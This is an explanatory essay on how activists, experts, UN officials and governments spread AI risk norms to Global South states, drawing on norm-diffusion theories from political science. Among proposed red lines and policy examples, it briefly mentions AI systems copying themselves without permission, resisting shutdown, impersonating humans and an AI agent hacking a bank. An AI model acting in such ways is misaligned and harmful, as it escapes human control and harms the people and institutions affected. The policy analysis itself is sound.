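# How transnational networks spread AI risk norms to Global South governments

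## Which norms, networks and governments are involved?

Since 2023, a loose collection of activists, researchers, foundations, UN officials and sympathetic governments has tried to persuade states in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need common international rules. On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations hosted an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states there to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risk, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

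Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China. A model can lose the label when others surpass it. The civil society groups whose joint statement appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) instead define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. By that definition, an older model could still count and the newest might not.

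### What a norm is

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives a definition of a norm commonly used in international politics, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The actors here are mostly states and AI developers. The word "appropriate" matters because a norm involves a moral judgement, and people disapprove of whoever breaks it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest identifying norms by looking for excuses. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept explaining why it had to go on using landmines in Korea. It would have had no reason to explain this if it had not recognised that other states were coming to think mines wrong. The equivalent for AI would be a company that skips outside testing and feels obliged to say why.

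The political scientist Martha Finnemore (2017) warns in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* that proposing a good policy does not create a norm, because other people have to accept that it applies to them. In her example, American condemnation of commercial cyber-espionage achieved little alone, and a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. She also separates norms from principles, which name a goal but leave open who must do what. "AI should be safe" is a principle, while "developers must let outside experts test a model before release" would be a norm if enough governments and developers believed it.

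Laws differ from norms in that they come out of a formal procedure, and within a country the state can compel people to obey them. Many norms have no legal standing, and some laws have no shared belief behind them. Finnemore's example is Saudi Arabia, which is a party to the UN convention on discrimination against women without sharing the belief behind it. The framework that Guterres proposed is a norm rather than a law. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, described it as neither a treaty nor regulation, but something that countries can use to build their own safety institutions, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

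By this strict test, most AI risk norms are still candidate norms. The term "AI risk norm" covers any standard meant to limit serious harm from AI, including those that only a minority of states accept so far.

### Five norms, from mildest to most demanding

1. Sharing information on incidents. Companies and governments tell one another when an AI system fails or does something dangerous. The harm to prevent is the same failure striking a second country because the first kept quiet. Norway and Finland included shared reporting of serious incidents in the statement they launched in September, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reporting also features among the priorities in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency issued in November. It is the mildest norm because nobody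 has to change what they build.

2. Independent testing. Somebody other than the developer examines a model before its release. This is meant to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public on its maker's word alone. The leaders who joined Norway and Finland want mandatory testing, by evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The expert groups behind AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) ask for more: auditors should choose the scope of their own tests and publish the results, and the rules should reach models that a company uses only internally. "Independent" can therefore mean quite different things.

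3. Agreed prohibitions, or "red lines". States ban certain uses or behaviours of AI outright, whatever the benefits. Their purpose is to prevent harms that nobody could undo, such as an engineered pandemic. The best-known campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, two non-profits, run together. Its examples include AI systems that impersonate humans, help build weapons of mass destruction or copy themselves without permission. The organisers endorse no particular line, however, and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. They asked governments for an agreement by the end of 2026, and in late November Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on his own, softer framework.

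4. A duty of human control. People must make certain decisions themselves and must be able to stop the system. The harm here is a machine that kills without a human decision, or one that nobody can switch off. Guterres told the Security Council that the choice to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings alone, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), and he wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The Norwegian and Finnish statement has a broader formula, under which all AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control.

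5. A pause or moratorium. Developers stop building frontier AI until certain conditions hold. A pause is meant to prevent the abilities of AI from outrunning the means of controlling it. More than 60 organisations and experts have backed a global moratorium, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They want governments to halt development, financing and sale at once, and investors to stop paying for it. A narrower version comes from AI Safety Connect and its partners, who would limit only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, until developers can do it safely.

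The order is rough, and the fourth item, human control, is the hardest to place. In a declaration it requires almost nothing of a government, but taken literally it can be stricter than most red lines. One example on the red-lines list would forbid developing any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it, and a developer would have to show that immediate shutdown was possible before going ahead.

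The five norms also depend on one another. Nobody can enforce a prohibition without testers, and the moratorium's supporters would lift it only after governments had set up independent certification, disclosure of serious incidents, shutdown mechanisms and a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, which are roughly the first four norms. Much of the disagreement between moderate and radical campaigners is therefore about whether development may continue while states build these safeguards.

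A government's formal acceptance of a norm is a weak guide to whether it follows that norm. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but some of them still carry out mass surveillance.

### Who carries the norms

Protest movements make the most demanding requests and rely on public attention. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, reported that the French group Pause IA had called a march for 14 November 2026 from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty to stop the AI race. Expert communities rely on knowledge. They supply the definitions, thresholds and test methods that officials seldom have time to produce, and they have the public backing of well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton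 and Yoshua Bengio.

Rights organisations usually worked on other issues before they took up AI. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, joined the moratorium call with groups that work on labour, gender, education and the environment. Their statement lists fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs alongside the threat to human existence. Some rights groups want a different starting point. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, from July 2026, the Forum and another coalition, the Global South Alliance, asked for a "Global South-led AI paradigm" built on rights and development.

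Foundations exert influence mainly by deciding which groups can afford staff, travel and research, but a funder can also campaign. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that signed the AI Safety Connect statement, both gives grants and campaigns for AI rules.

UN bodies contribute meetings, reports and a claim to represent everyone. Their senior officials also act as advocates. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI and warned the Human Rights Council that very few men control the technology, with almost nothing to limit them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Groups of governments come closest to being able to act. Twenty states, including Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, signed the Norwegian and Finnish call when it appeared, as did the European Commission, and 32 states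 had signed by 20 November. France's Paris Call had fewer government signatories, 18 by the time of the Bridgetown summit, but 11 AI leaders have also signed it.

These carriers overlap a good deal. CeSIA and The Future Society run the red-lines campaign and issued the September statement with AI Safety Connect. In that statement they welcomed the Norwegian and Finnish call, cited Türk and urged more governments to join. The red-lines signatories include PauseAI, the Nigerian digital rights group Paradigm Initiative and a special adviser to Nigeria's education minister. Political scientists call this kind of web a transnational advocacy network, in which activists, experts, funders and officials in several countries share values and regularly exchange information.

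### The Global South and its limits

"Global South" is the usual name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The term is more political than geographical, since it includes India, which lies north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which lies south of it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority", which they define by a history of economic marginalisation and racial classification.

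The nearest thing to a membership list for the Global South is the Group of 77 (G77), a UN bloc of developing countries that now has more than 130 members. Singapore belongs to it, although its people are richer on average than those of most European countries. China presents itself as part of the Global South and works with the bloc under the name "G77 and China". Okolo and Raji put China's share of the world's AI patents at 69.7 per cent, against 14.2 per cent for the United States. They also report that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, against 67 per cent worldwide. Because the Global South includes places in such different positions, the category explains little about AI policy by itself.

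Even without the two outliers, interests differ enough that claims about what "the Global South wants" deserve some suspicion. India has a large pool of engineers and a home market of more than 1.4 billion people, and it can reasonably hope to build powerful models of its own. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and will buy nearly all the AI it uses. Nigeria has Africa's largest population and hundreds of languages, many of which current models handle badly. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has courted foreign AI investors by promising light regulation. Barbados might see a rule requiring independent testing as protection, while India might see it as a burden on local firms and Argentina as a deterrent to investors.

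### Why these governments matter

Few governments in the Global South host a frontier AI developer, so a duty to test models before release would bind hardly any companies in their countries. Their agreement still matters because a norm exists only where a community shares it. A standard accepted by the United States, China and a dozen European countries does not become a global norm until the rest of the world adopts it.

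Votes at the UN are the most visible form of that agreement. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so the G77's members could pass a resolution without outside help if they voted together. Assembly resolutions are generally not binding, but they show how widely states share an expectation. According to Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017.

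Some governments have more direct leverage through their markets. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to sell in a country. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the right to cut off a model in an emergency as "a condition of the sale". India could put pressure on companies with such a condition. Barbados probably could not do so alone, and Okolo and Raji describe how countries that lack their own systems come to depend on foreign ones, which makes those systems hard to refuse.

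Minerals are a more speculative source of leverage. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a leading source of tantalum, a metal in many electronic components, and Chile mines more copper than any other country. China has used such a position by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths. But an export ban also hurts the seller and would be a blunt way to obtain something as specific as a testing rule.

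Data-centre sites may be more useful, because a host government controls land, power and water and can attach conditions to all of them. Nearly half the world's data centres are in the United States, according to Okolo and Raji, but the industry's need for power and water is growing fast. In July, Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, Guterres warned that data centres could use more electricity than all but five countries by 2030. He added that their water use could equal a year's needs for everyone in sub-Saharan Africa. But governments that want the investment may compete by asking for less.

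The last reason is exposure to harm. High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited before the Bridgetown summit. AI models also perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Although exposure gives a country no power over a developer in California, it can add to the country's standing. Finnemore observes that victims of cyber-attacks, such as Estonia in 2007, may have particular legitimacy when they promote new norms. Mottley argued from a similar position in Bridgetown when she said, in answer to a question, that a frontier lab should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

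## How does a norm travel from activists to governments?

Campaigners for human rights and disarmament have often had little power over their targets, just as Barbados has little power over an AI laboratory in California. Since the 1990s, political scientists have tried to explain how some of these campaigners still changed what governments do. The best-known explanations cover different stages: how activists find stronger allies, how a standard spreads from a few states to most, and how governments come to comply with agreements they have signed.

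### The boomerang pattern

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink set out the boomerang pattern in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). A local group whose own government ignores or represses it sends information to organisations abroad. Those organisations lobby their own governments, or an international body such as the World Bank, which then put pressure on the group's government. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* sums up the route as local, international, local.

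Argentina is one of Keck and Sikkink's main cases. The armed forces seized power there in 1976, abducted thousands of people and denied holding them. Relatives and local rights groups could get no answer from the courts, so they passed testimony abroad. Amnesty International sent a mission in 1976 and published a list of the disappeared in 1977. The United States cut military aid and held up export financing until the junta agreed to invite the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which visited in 1979. New disappearances fell over this period. It is hard to say how much outside pressure contributed, because by then the junta had crushed most of the armed opposition.

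Keck and Sikkink identify four tactics that these networks use, including information, symbolic and leverage politics. Information politics means quickly gathering credible facts and getting them to people who can act on them, as Amnesty did with its list. Symbolic politics uses a story, image or event to make a distant problem vivid. Pause IA's planned march between embassies in Paris is a small example. Leverage politics means recruiting a stronger actor to put pressure on the target, either materially, such as through aid or trade, or morally, through shaming.

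Accountability politics means holding the powerful to promises they have already made. The Soviet Union accepted the human rights clauses of the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, and dissidents in Moscow then formed a group to report on whether it complied. AI campaigners could use similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the limits they had set.

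### Where AI strains the pattern

In Argentina, the victims and the government that harmed them were in the same country, and help came from stronger states. With frontier AI, campaigners mostly want to change what firms and governments in the United States and China do. Activists in San Francisco, London or Paris who cannot get a moratorium or a testing rule from Washington look for support in Nairobi, Brasília or Bridgetown. A Southern government that agrees with them can vote at the UN, sign agreements or use access to its market to put pressure on those American and Chinese targets.

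*Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes an "inverse boomerang", in which international NGOs that meet an obstacle at the international level start the campaign themselves and bring in local groups. The article is not about AI. AI campaigners do something similar, but they want Southern governments as allies as well as Southern activists.

The United States could withhold aid from Argentina, but no African or Caribbean government has comparable leverage over the United States or China, so it can add mostly moral pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the UN and the World Bank may have leverage over weak states, while networks that deal with powerful states have to persuade them because they can rarely coerce them. An AI campaign may therefore find it much easier to win over the governments it needs as allies than those it wants to restrain.

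Where a campaign begins also affects its claim to speak for people. When local activists ask for foreign help, outsiders generally assume that the campaign represents local interests and answers to local people, at least in part. A campaign that begins in the North has to show that it does.

The older pattern still occurs. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former content moderator in Nairobi, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in a Kenyan court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit in London. As in the original model, he began with a local grievance and found allies abroad, but his target was a Californian company, not his own government.

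In *Beyond the Boomerang*, Pallas and Bloodgood (2022) argue that the conditions behind the 1998 boomerang model have changed, and propose the term "transcalar" for advocacy that works across local, national and global levels without one standard route. The description suits AI campaigning well, but nearly any sequence of events would fit it, so it is harder to test than the boomerang model, which predicts who moves first.

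### From the first adopters to the rest

The boomerang model explains how pressure reaches one government. To explain how a norm spreads to most of the world, Finnemore and Sikkink divided its "life cycle" into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

A norm's emergence depends on norm entrepreneurs, the people or organisations that try to persuade others to accept it. One example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped to found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. To succeed, he had to win over commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and one that has other purposes, such as the UN, will shape the norm to fit those purposes.

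Much of a norm entrepreneur's work is finding the right words. Campaigners against female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies approve of male circumcision. They gained support when they renamed it and presented it as violence against women, which tied it to human rights norms that governments already accepted. Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns cross cultures most easily when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and the causal chain is short. An autonomous weapon that kills a civilian fits that description, but loss of control over a future AI system has no victims yet, and the steps leading to it are disputed. This may be one reason campaigners so often compare AI with nuclear weapons.

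The evidence that a norm is emerging consists of campaigners making their case, officials answering them, and early adopters having strong movements at home. Women's suffrage is the best-studied case. Up to 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations. New Zealand, Australia and Finland did so first, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later, so small states can lead.

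A cascade begins when enough states have adopted the norm for others to follow quickly, often without domestic pressure. Twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention in the United States launched the demand. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute the acceleration to what they call socialisation. Governments praise those that conform and criticise those that do not, sometimes with sanctions or rewards, and leaders go along because they want legitimacy, belonging, or the good opinion of others.

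Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink suggest, based on the suffrage and landmine cases, that a norm cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. That would now be 65 of the 193 UN members. The Norwegian and Finnish call has 32 signatories, about half that number.

Finnemore and Sikkink offer this figure as a tentative hypothesis and admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way of predicting when. Their claim that cascades rarely begin earlier does not mean that one will begin at 65 states. Some states also count for more than others. They call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and add that a state may also matter because of its moral stature, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela when it backed the landmine ban.

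The United States and China are critical states for almost every AI risk norm, because the norm is unlikely to achieve its purpose without them. The landmine norm spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. That precedent is only partly encouraging for AI campaigners, because clearing a country's minefields makes its people safer whatever the United States does. A country with no frontier developer gains little protection from signing an AI agreement if American and Chinese companies carry on as before.

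Early signatures on AI norms are harder to interpret than early adoptions of women's suffrage. A parliament that enfranchised women had to change its own elections, but Kenya or Barbados can endorse mandatory testing and change almost nothing at home, because the companies that would have to submit to it are elsewhere. For suffrage, adoption without domestic pressure was the mark of a norm cascade. For AI, it may show only that signing required little of the government. Better evidence would be governments giving something up, for instance by refusing a popular model that no outsider had tested, or governments that have not signed beginning to make excuses.

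Internalisation is the stage at which people take the norm for granted. Few people now debate whether slavery is useful or whether women should vote. Much of this acceptance comes through professional training. Doctors learn to value life above other things, and engineers might similarly learn not to release untested models. Researchers look for an absence of debate as evidence of internalisation, but people don't debate norms they have never heard of either, so the absence counts as evidence only when the practice is also universal.

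### The same norm among ten states

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) helps explain why a cascade may start in one place but not in another that looks just like it. In its main example, a crowd that might riot, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Granovetter meant the model to apply to any yes-or-no choice whose costs and benefits depend on how many others have made it, and adopting a norm can be such a choice.

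Suppose ten states have thresholds of 0 through 9, where a state's threshold is the number of other states that must adopt a norm before it will. The state with threshold 0 adopts the norm unprompted. Its adoption is enough for the state with threshold 1, those two are enough for the state with threshold 2, and after ten rounds all ten have adopted.

If the state with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the thresholds would be 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first state would still adopt, but every other state would be waiting for at least two adopters, so the process would stop at one. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6.

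In symbols, let n(t) be the number of states that have adopted by round t, and F(n) the number of states whose threshold is n or less. Then

n(t + 1) = F(n(t))

and the process stops when F(n) = n. In the first group F(n) is always n + 1 until all ten are in. In the second group F(1) = 1, so it sticks at one.

An observer who saw only the results would probably conclude that the first ten governments believed in the norm and that the second ten included one outlier. Granovetter warns that people's convictions can't safely be inferred from the outcome. Two AI norms, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves and a ban on systems that impersonate people, could have nearly the same support among governments, yet one could be adopted by ten governments and the other by only one.

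A second adopter would restart adoption in the stalled group. F(2) is 3, so if campaigners persuaded either of the states with threshold 2 to adopt early, the rest would follow one by one. The tipping point in that group is two states out of ten. Other sets of thresholds would have a different tipping point or none, which is a reason to doubt that the tipping point is always a third of states. Campaigners cannot know the thresholds in advance.

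Relationships also affect whether a norm spreads. Granovetter imagines a person who will riot once half the crowd has. Only 48 out of 100 people have joined, but this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and gives friends double weight. The person therefore perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. A state that gives double weight to a close ally could restart the stalled cascade in the same way. Such ties can also work against a norm, because a state whose allies are all holding out will perceive less support than there is. When Granovetter's colleagues simulated friendships in crowds of 100, the stalled crowd rarely grew beyond five to ten rioters, and the crowd in which everyone would have rioted without friendships usually ended with one rioter.

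Granovetter found that sudden jumps also occur when thresholds follow a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied only the spread. As the spread widened, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The wider spread produced more rioters because it included more people willing to act early. A region whose governments disagree sharply about AI may therefore be a better place for campaigners to start than one where all of them are mildly sympathetic.

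Granovetter's model takes thresholds as given, while campaigners spend most of their time trying to lower them. The simple version also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else has done and that nobody backs out. It treats adoption as all or nothing, but governments can partly adopt a norm in many ways.

### Why governments copy one another

A threshold marks when a government will follow others but does not explain why. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) compares four explanations that social scientists have given for the spread of policies across countries: coercion, competition, learning and social construction. The *Introduction* to a 2006 journal symposium on the spread of liberal policies (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett) calls the fourth "emulation". If a Southern government decided to require independent testing of AI models before their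 release, each mechanism would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | Why the government adopts the rule | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger state or a lender attaches aid, loans or trade to it | The condition appears in the terms of the deal, and enforcement fades once the pressure ends |
| Competition | Officials expect the rule to win investment or exports, or fear losing them to a rival that has one | Adoption follows the country's economic rivals more closely than its neighbours or friends |
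| Learning | Officials see that testing has worked elsewhere | Officials cite results, and versions that failed do not spread |
| Emulation | Respected peers and experts treat testing as what a responsible state does | The text closely copies a foreign model, even where local conditions are quite different |

In practice the mechanisms mix. A ministry may borrow a rule both because donors like it and because its officials admire the country that wrote it. As for which matter most, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, in the concluding chapter of a book on the spread of markets and democracy, report strong support for competition and emulation and much less for fully rational learning, which requires more information and better inference than governments can manage.

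Their evidence came from areas such as taxation and privatisation, so it applies to AI only by analogy. The scope for learning seems limited so far, because few rules on frontier AI are old enough to have results that governments could learn from. The effect of competition is harder to predict. Countries that compete for mobile capital watch one another's taxes and investor protections, and the same rivalry could lead them to weaken rules on AI developers. Emulation is the mechanism closest to Finnemore and Sikkink's account of a cascade, and it works best on commitments that are public and easy to make, such as joint statements.

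Countries can adopt similar policies without influencing one another. Simmons and colleagues study how the earlier choices of some countries affect the later choices of others. If an AI agent attacked banks in twelve countries and all twelve passed laws within a month, they might have been responding independently to the same shock. To show that a norm had travelled, a researcher would need further evidence, such as borrowed wording, shared advisers or an order of adoption that followed contacts between governments.

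### From signing to obeying

The spiral model describes five phases that a government that violates human rights goes through internally when it comes under pressure. It was the centrepiece of *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), as Risse and Ropp recall in their *Introduction and overview* to the sequel.

1. Repression. The government abuses people and keeps information from getting out. Activists have to document the abuses before anything else can happen.
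2. Denial. Foreign critics raise the abuses, and the government rejects the criticism as interference in its affairs. Denial counts as a step forward, because the government now feels obliged to answer.
3. Tactical concessions. To ease the pressure, the government frees some prisoners or signs an agreement. It may mean nothing by this, but domestic groups gain room to organise and can quote its own words back to it.
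4. Prescriptive status. The government ratifies treaties, changes its laws and sets up bodies to hear complaints. It stops disputing the norm, even if officials still break it.
5. Rule-consistent behaviour. Officials follow the norm as a matter of routine.

The model includes several rounds of the boomerang pattern because each phase needs renewed pressure from abroad and from domestic groups. Governments can stall or backslide, especially when foreign attention fades after the first concessions.

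With AI, the actor under pressure is usually a company. A developer in denial would dismiss severe risks as speculation, and one making tactical concessions would publish voluntary commitments while lobbying against laws. Strong evidence of the fifth phase would be a company delaying or cancelling a profitable model because outside testers found a problem. The Seoul promises fall somewhere around the third phase. They are useful to campaigners even if some signatories were insincere, because the companies can no longer say they never accepted the principle.

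*The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, 2013) extended the study of compliance to corporations and to great powers, both democratic and authoritarian. AI campaigners face these same difficult targets. Great powers depend less on other countries' aid and approval than Argentina did in the 1970s. The model also relies on activists inside the target country. American campaigners can sue, lobby and vote, while China leaves far less room for independent groups. Kenyan or Barbadian activists can add outside pressure but cannot replace a domestic movement.

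A Southern government may also accept a norm sincerely and still fail to carry it out. *The Transatlantic Relationship and the future Global Governance*, a working paper, applies the spiral model to what it calls areas of limited statehood, where the authorities lack the means to enforce their own decisions. An example would be a country that has a testing rule but no testers. More shaming would achieve nothing there, but training and money might help.

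### Objections to the life cycle

The life-cycle model remains the usual starting point for research on norms, but it has attracted several serious criticisms. One is that it relies mainly on cases that succeeded, such as votes for women and the landmine ban, and studying mainly successes tends to produce a path that leads to success. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point, and they mention the temperance movement, which many suffrage campaigners also organised but which failed to win a critical mass of states. But they give no rate of failure, so researchers cannot use the model to estimate how likely a new AI norm is to get from 32 states to 65.

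Counts of how many states have adopted a norm are also rough. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified the landmine treaty in December 1997, but the treaty only opened for signature that month, and most ratifications, which legally bind a state, came later. The problem is worse for AI because most of the documents that governments have signed are statements that cannot be ratified. Counting every signature as an adoption could show a cascade where counting only laws would show none.

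Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True, in *Rethinking the Life Cycles of International Norms* (2012), argue that a norm does not pass through the stages unchanged. In their view, norms spread partly because they are vague, which lets people fill them with different content and keep arguing about it after adoption. "Human control" of AI seems to be such a norm, since Norway, China and an arms manufacturer could all endorse it and mean different things. Vagueness may help the phrase spread, but Finnemore and Sikkink report a body of research that finds clear and specific norms more effective. Campaigners may have to choose between wording that many governments will sign and wording that constrains them.

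Norms can also decay. Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009) traces how American officials after 2001 reopened the question of torture, which had seemed settled. The original model has three stages and does not cover decay, although it does not require a norm to complete all three.

The life cycle model is least developed on persuasion, the main mechanism in its first stage. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that political scientists have no good theory of why some arguments persuade people and others do not. This gap matters more when the norm comes from abroad, because the model divides governments into leaders and followers, and followers can do little except conform or hold out. Governments in the Global South have usually done more, often reworking foreign norms to fit their own beliefs, interests and institutions.

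## Why do governments adapt or refuse norms that come from abroad?

The political scientist Amitav Acharya offers the best-known theory of how governments rework foreign norms in *How Ideas Spread* (2004). He objects that early research on norms depicted campaigners teaching good universal standards to places with bad local ones, and treated resistance as a moral failing. He argues that many local beliefs are themselves legitimate norms, and that most contests between foreign and local norms end somewhere between wholesale acceptance and rejection.

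### Localisation

Acharya calls the middle course localisation, in which local actors rework a foreign norm until it fits reasonably well with their existing beliefs and practices. They may attach it to an existing norm, which he calls grafting, and cut away the parts that don't fit, which he calls pruning. Outsiders can graft too. Campaigners against chemical weapons, for example, drew on a much older norm against poison. In localisation, however, the content of the foreign idea changes, and local people make most of the changes.

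Acharya took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia. The Dutch historian Jacob van Leur argued that the region's rulers sought out Hindu political ideas themselves, rather than receiving them from Indian conquerors or traders. They wanted these ideas because the Hindu notion of a universal sovereign raised their standing, and they kept their older belief in a ruler's innate spiritual energy. Later historians thought van Leur had exaggerated the local initiative, but they accepted his basic observation.

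The process has four steps, each with its own condition.

1. Resistance. Local actors doubt that the norm is useful and fear for their own practices. They move on only if some of them come to think it could strengthen institutions they already have. Those institutions must still command respect but look inadequate for some new problem.
2. Local initiative. Insiders borrow the norm and explain its value to a local audience. They must be credible, and nobody should regard them as stooges of outside forces.
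3. Adaptation. The insiders graft and prune, and may adjust local practice as well. This requires some existing norm to which they can attach the foreign one.
4. Amplification. Local actors build new institutions out of the mixture. The borrowing has to offer some of their own norms wider recognition abroad.

If people have already lost faith in a local norm, a foreign one may replace it outright. The campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded around 1900 partly because Chinese reformers already wanted to raise women's status. Attempts to ban female circumcision in Kenya in the 1930s failed because nationalists treated the practice as part of their identity.

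Acharya tests the theory on two proposals to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders called for an Asian security body modelled on the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which had binding commitments and inspections. ASEAN governments worried that this would threaten their informal way of working, and they disliked taking instructions from outsiders. A network of think tanks in the region then reworked the idea, keeping the inclusion of rivals in one forum and the rejection of deterrence but dropping the legal obligations and the link between security and domestic politics. The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 with China, Russia and the United States among its members. It had no secretariat, and its measures were voluntary. Officials replaced the phrase "conflict resolution"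 in its plans because they found it too Western.

The second proposal came from Surin Pitsuwan, who became Thailand's foreign minister in 1997. He wanted ASEAN to relax its rule against interfering in members' domestic affairs when those affairs harmed their neighbours. The idea drew on Western thinking about humanitarian intervention, and the Asian financial crisis seemed to show the need for it. The proposal produced only a few weak instruments. If Western support had decided the outcomes, they would have been reversed, since the United States had at first opposed a regional security forum. Acharya argues that the forum promised ASEAN a larger role and suited its habit of avoiding military pacts, while Pitsuwan's proposal weakened non-interference, the norm ASEAN members valued most.

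Acharya's two cases come from one region, and he knew how both had ended. Someone who saw ASEAN's hostile first reaction in 1990 could easily have concluded that the security forum had no chance, so the theory explains outcomes better than it predicts them.

Governments in the forum also pruned the norm, keeping the dialogue and removing the inspections. They could similarly praise independent testing of AI but make it voluntary. By Acharya's standard, pruning should leave a norm's core intact. A government that added tests in Yoruba or Haitian Creole would meet that standard, but one that accepted the developer's own report in place of independent testing would not.

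### Norm subsidiarity

Some governments respond to powerful outsiders by writing their own rules. Acharya calls this norm subsidiarity in *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011), and defines it as local actors creating rules to protect their autonomy from dominance, neglect, violation or abuse by stronger central actors. His main case is the 1955 Asian-African conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, and other leaders promoted a norm against joining Cold War alliances, especially the American-backed Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. Thailand and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian countries that had joined it.

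An older example comes from Latin America. After Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902 over unpaid debts, Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, argued that no state should collect debts by force. A diluted version of this rule, which a weaker state had proposed in self-defence, entered international law at The Hague in 1907. *Globalising the Indigenous* argues that people without a government to represent them, including indigenous communities and undocumented migrants, also create human rights norms and export them.

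Mottley's demand that AI models be sold with a right to cut them off in an emergency looks like an early attempt at such a rule. It would protect Barbados from a company that it cannot regulate at home. Acharya also includes neglect, which can give a government a motive to make its own rules when models work badly in its languages or when important negotiations take place without it. Such a rule may help AI safety campaigners or conflict with their plans, and the government that makes it may not care which.

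### Translators

In *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry follows activists, lawyers, social workers and officials who move between UN meetings and communities in Asia and the Pacific. They act as translators, presenting global rights in local terms and restating local complaints in the language of rights so that legislators, donors and UN committees will recognise them.

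One of her cases concerns rural women in Hong Kong's New Territories, who could not inherit family land under customary law. Many of them thought the problem was that their relatives had failed in their duties. Women's groups and a sympathetic legislator described it as sex discrimination, and the law changed in 1994.

Merry distinguishes copying a foreign programme with superficial changes from merging it with a local institution. Hong Kong's classes for violent husbands were largely copies of a model from Duluth, Minnesota. India's *nari adalats*, or women's courts, combined the idea of women's rights with the village practice of settling disputes in public. In either case, translators have to make a right sound familiar to persuade people, but a right that fits perfectly with local custom gives nobody a reason to behave differently. Translators also tend to attract suspicion from both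 sides, because they depend on foreign money and local trust.

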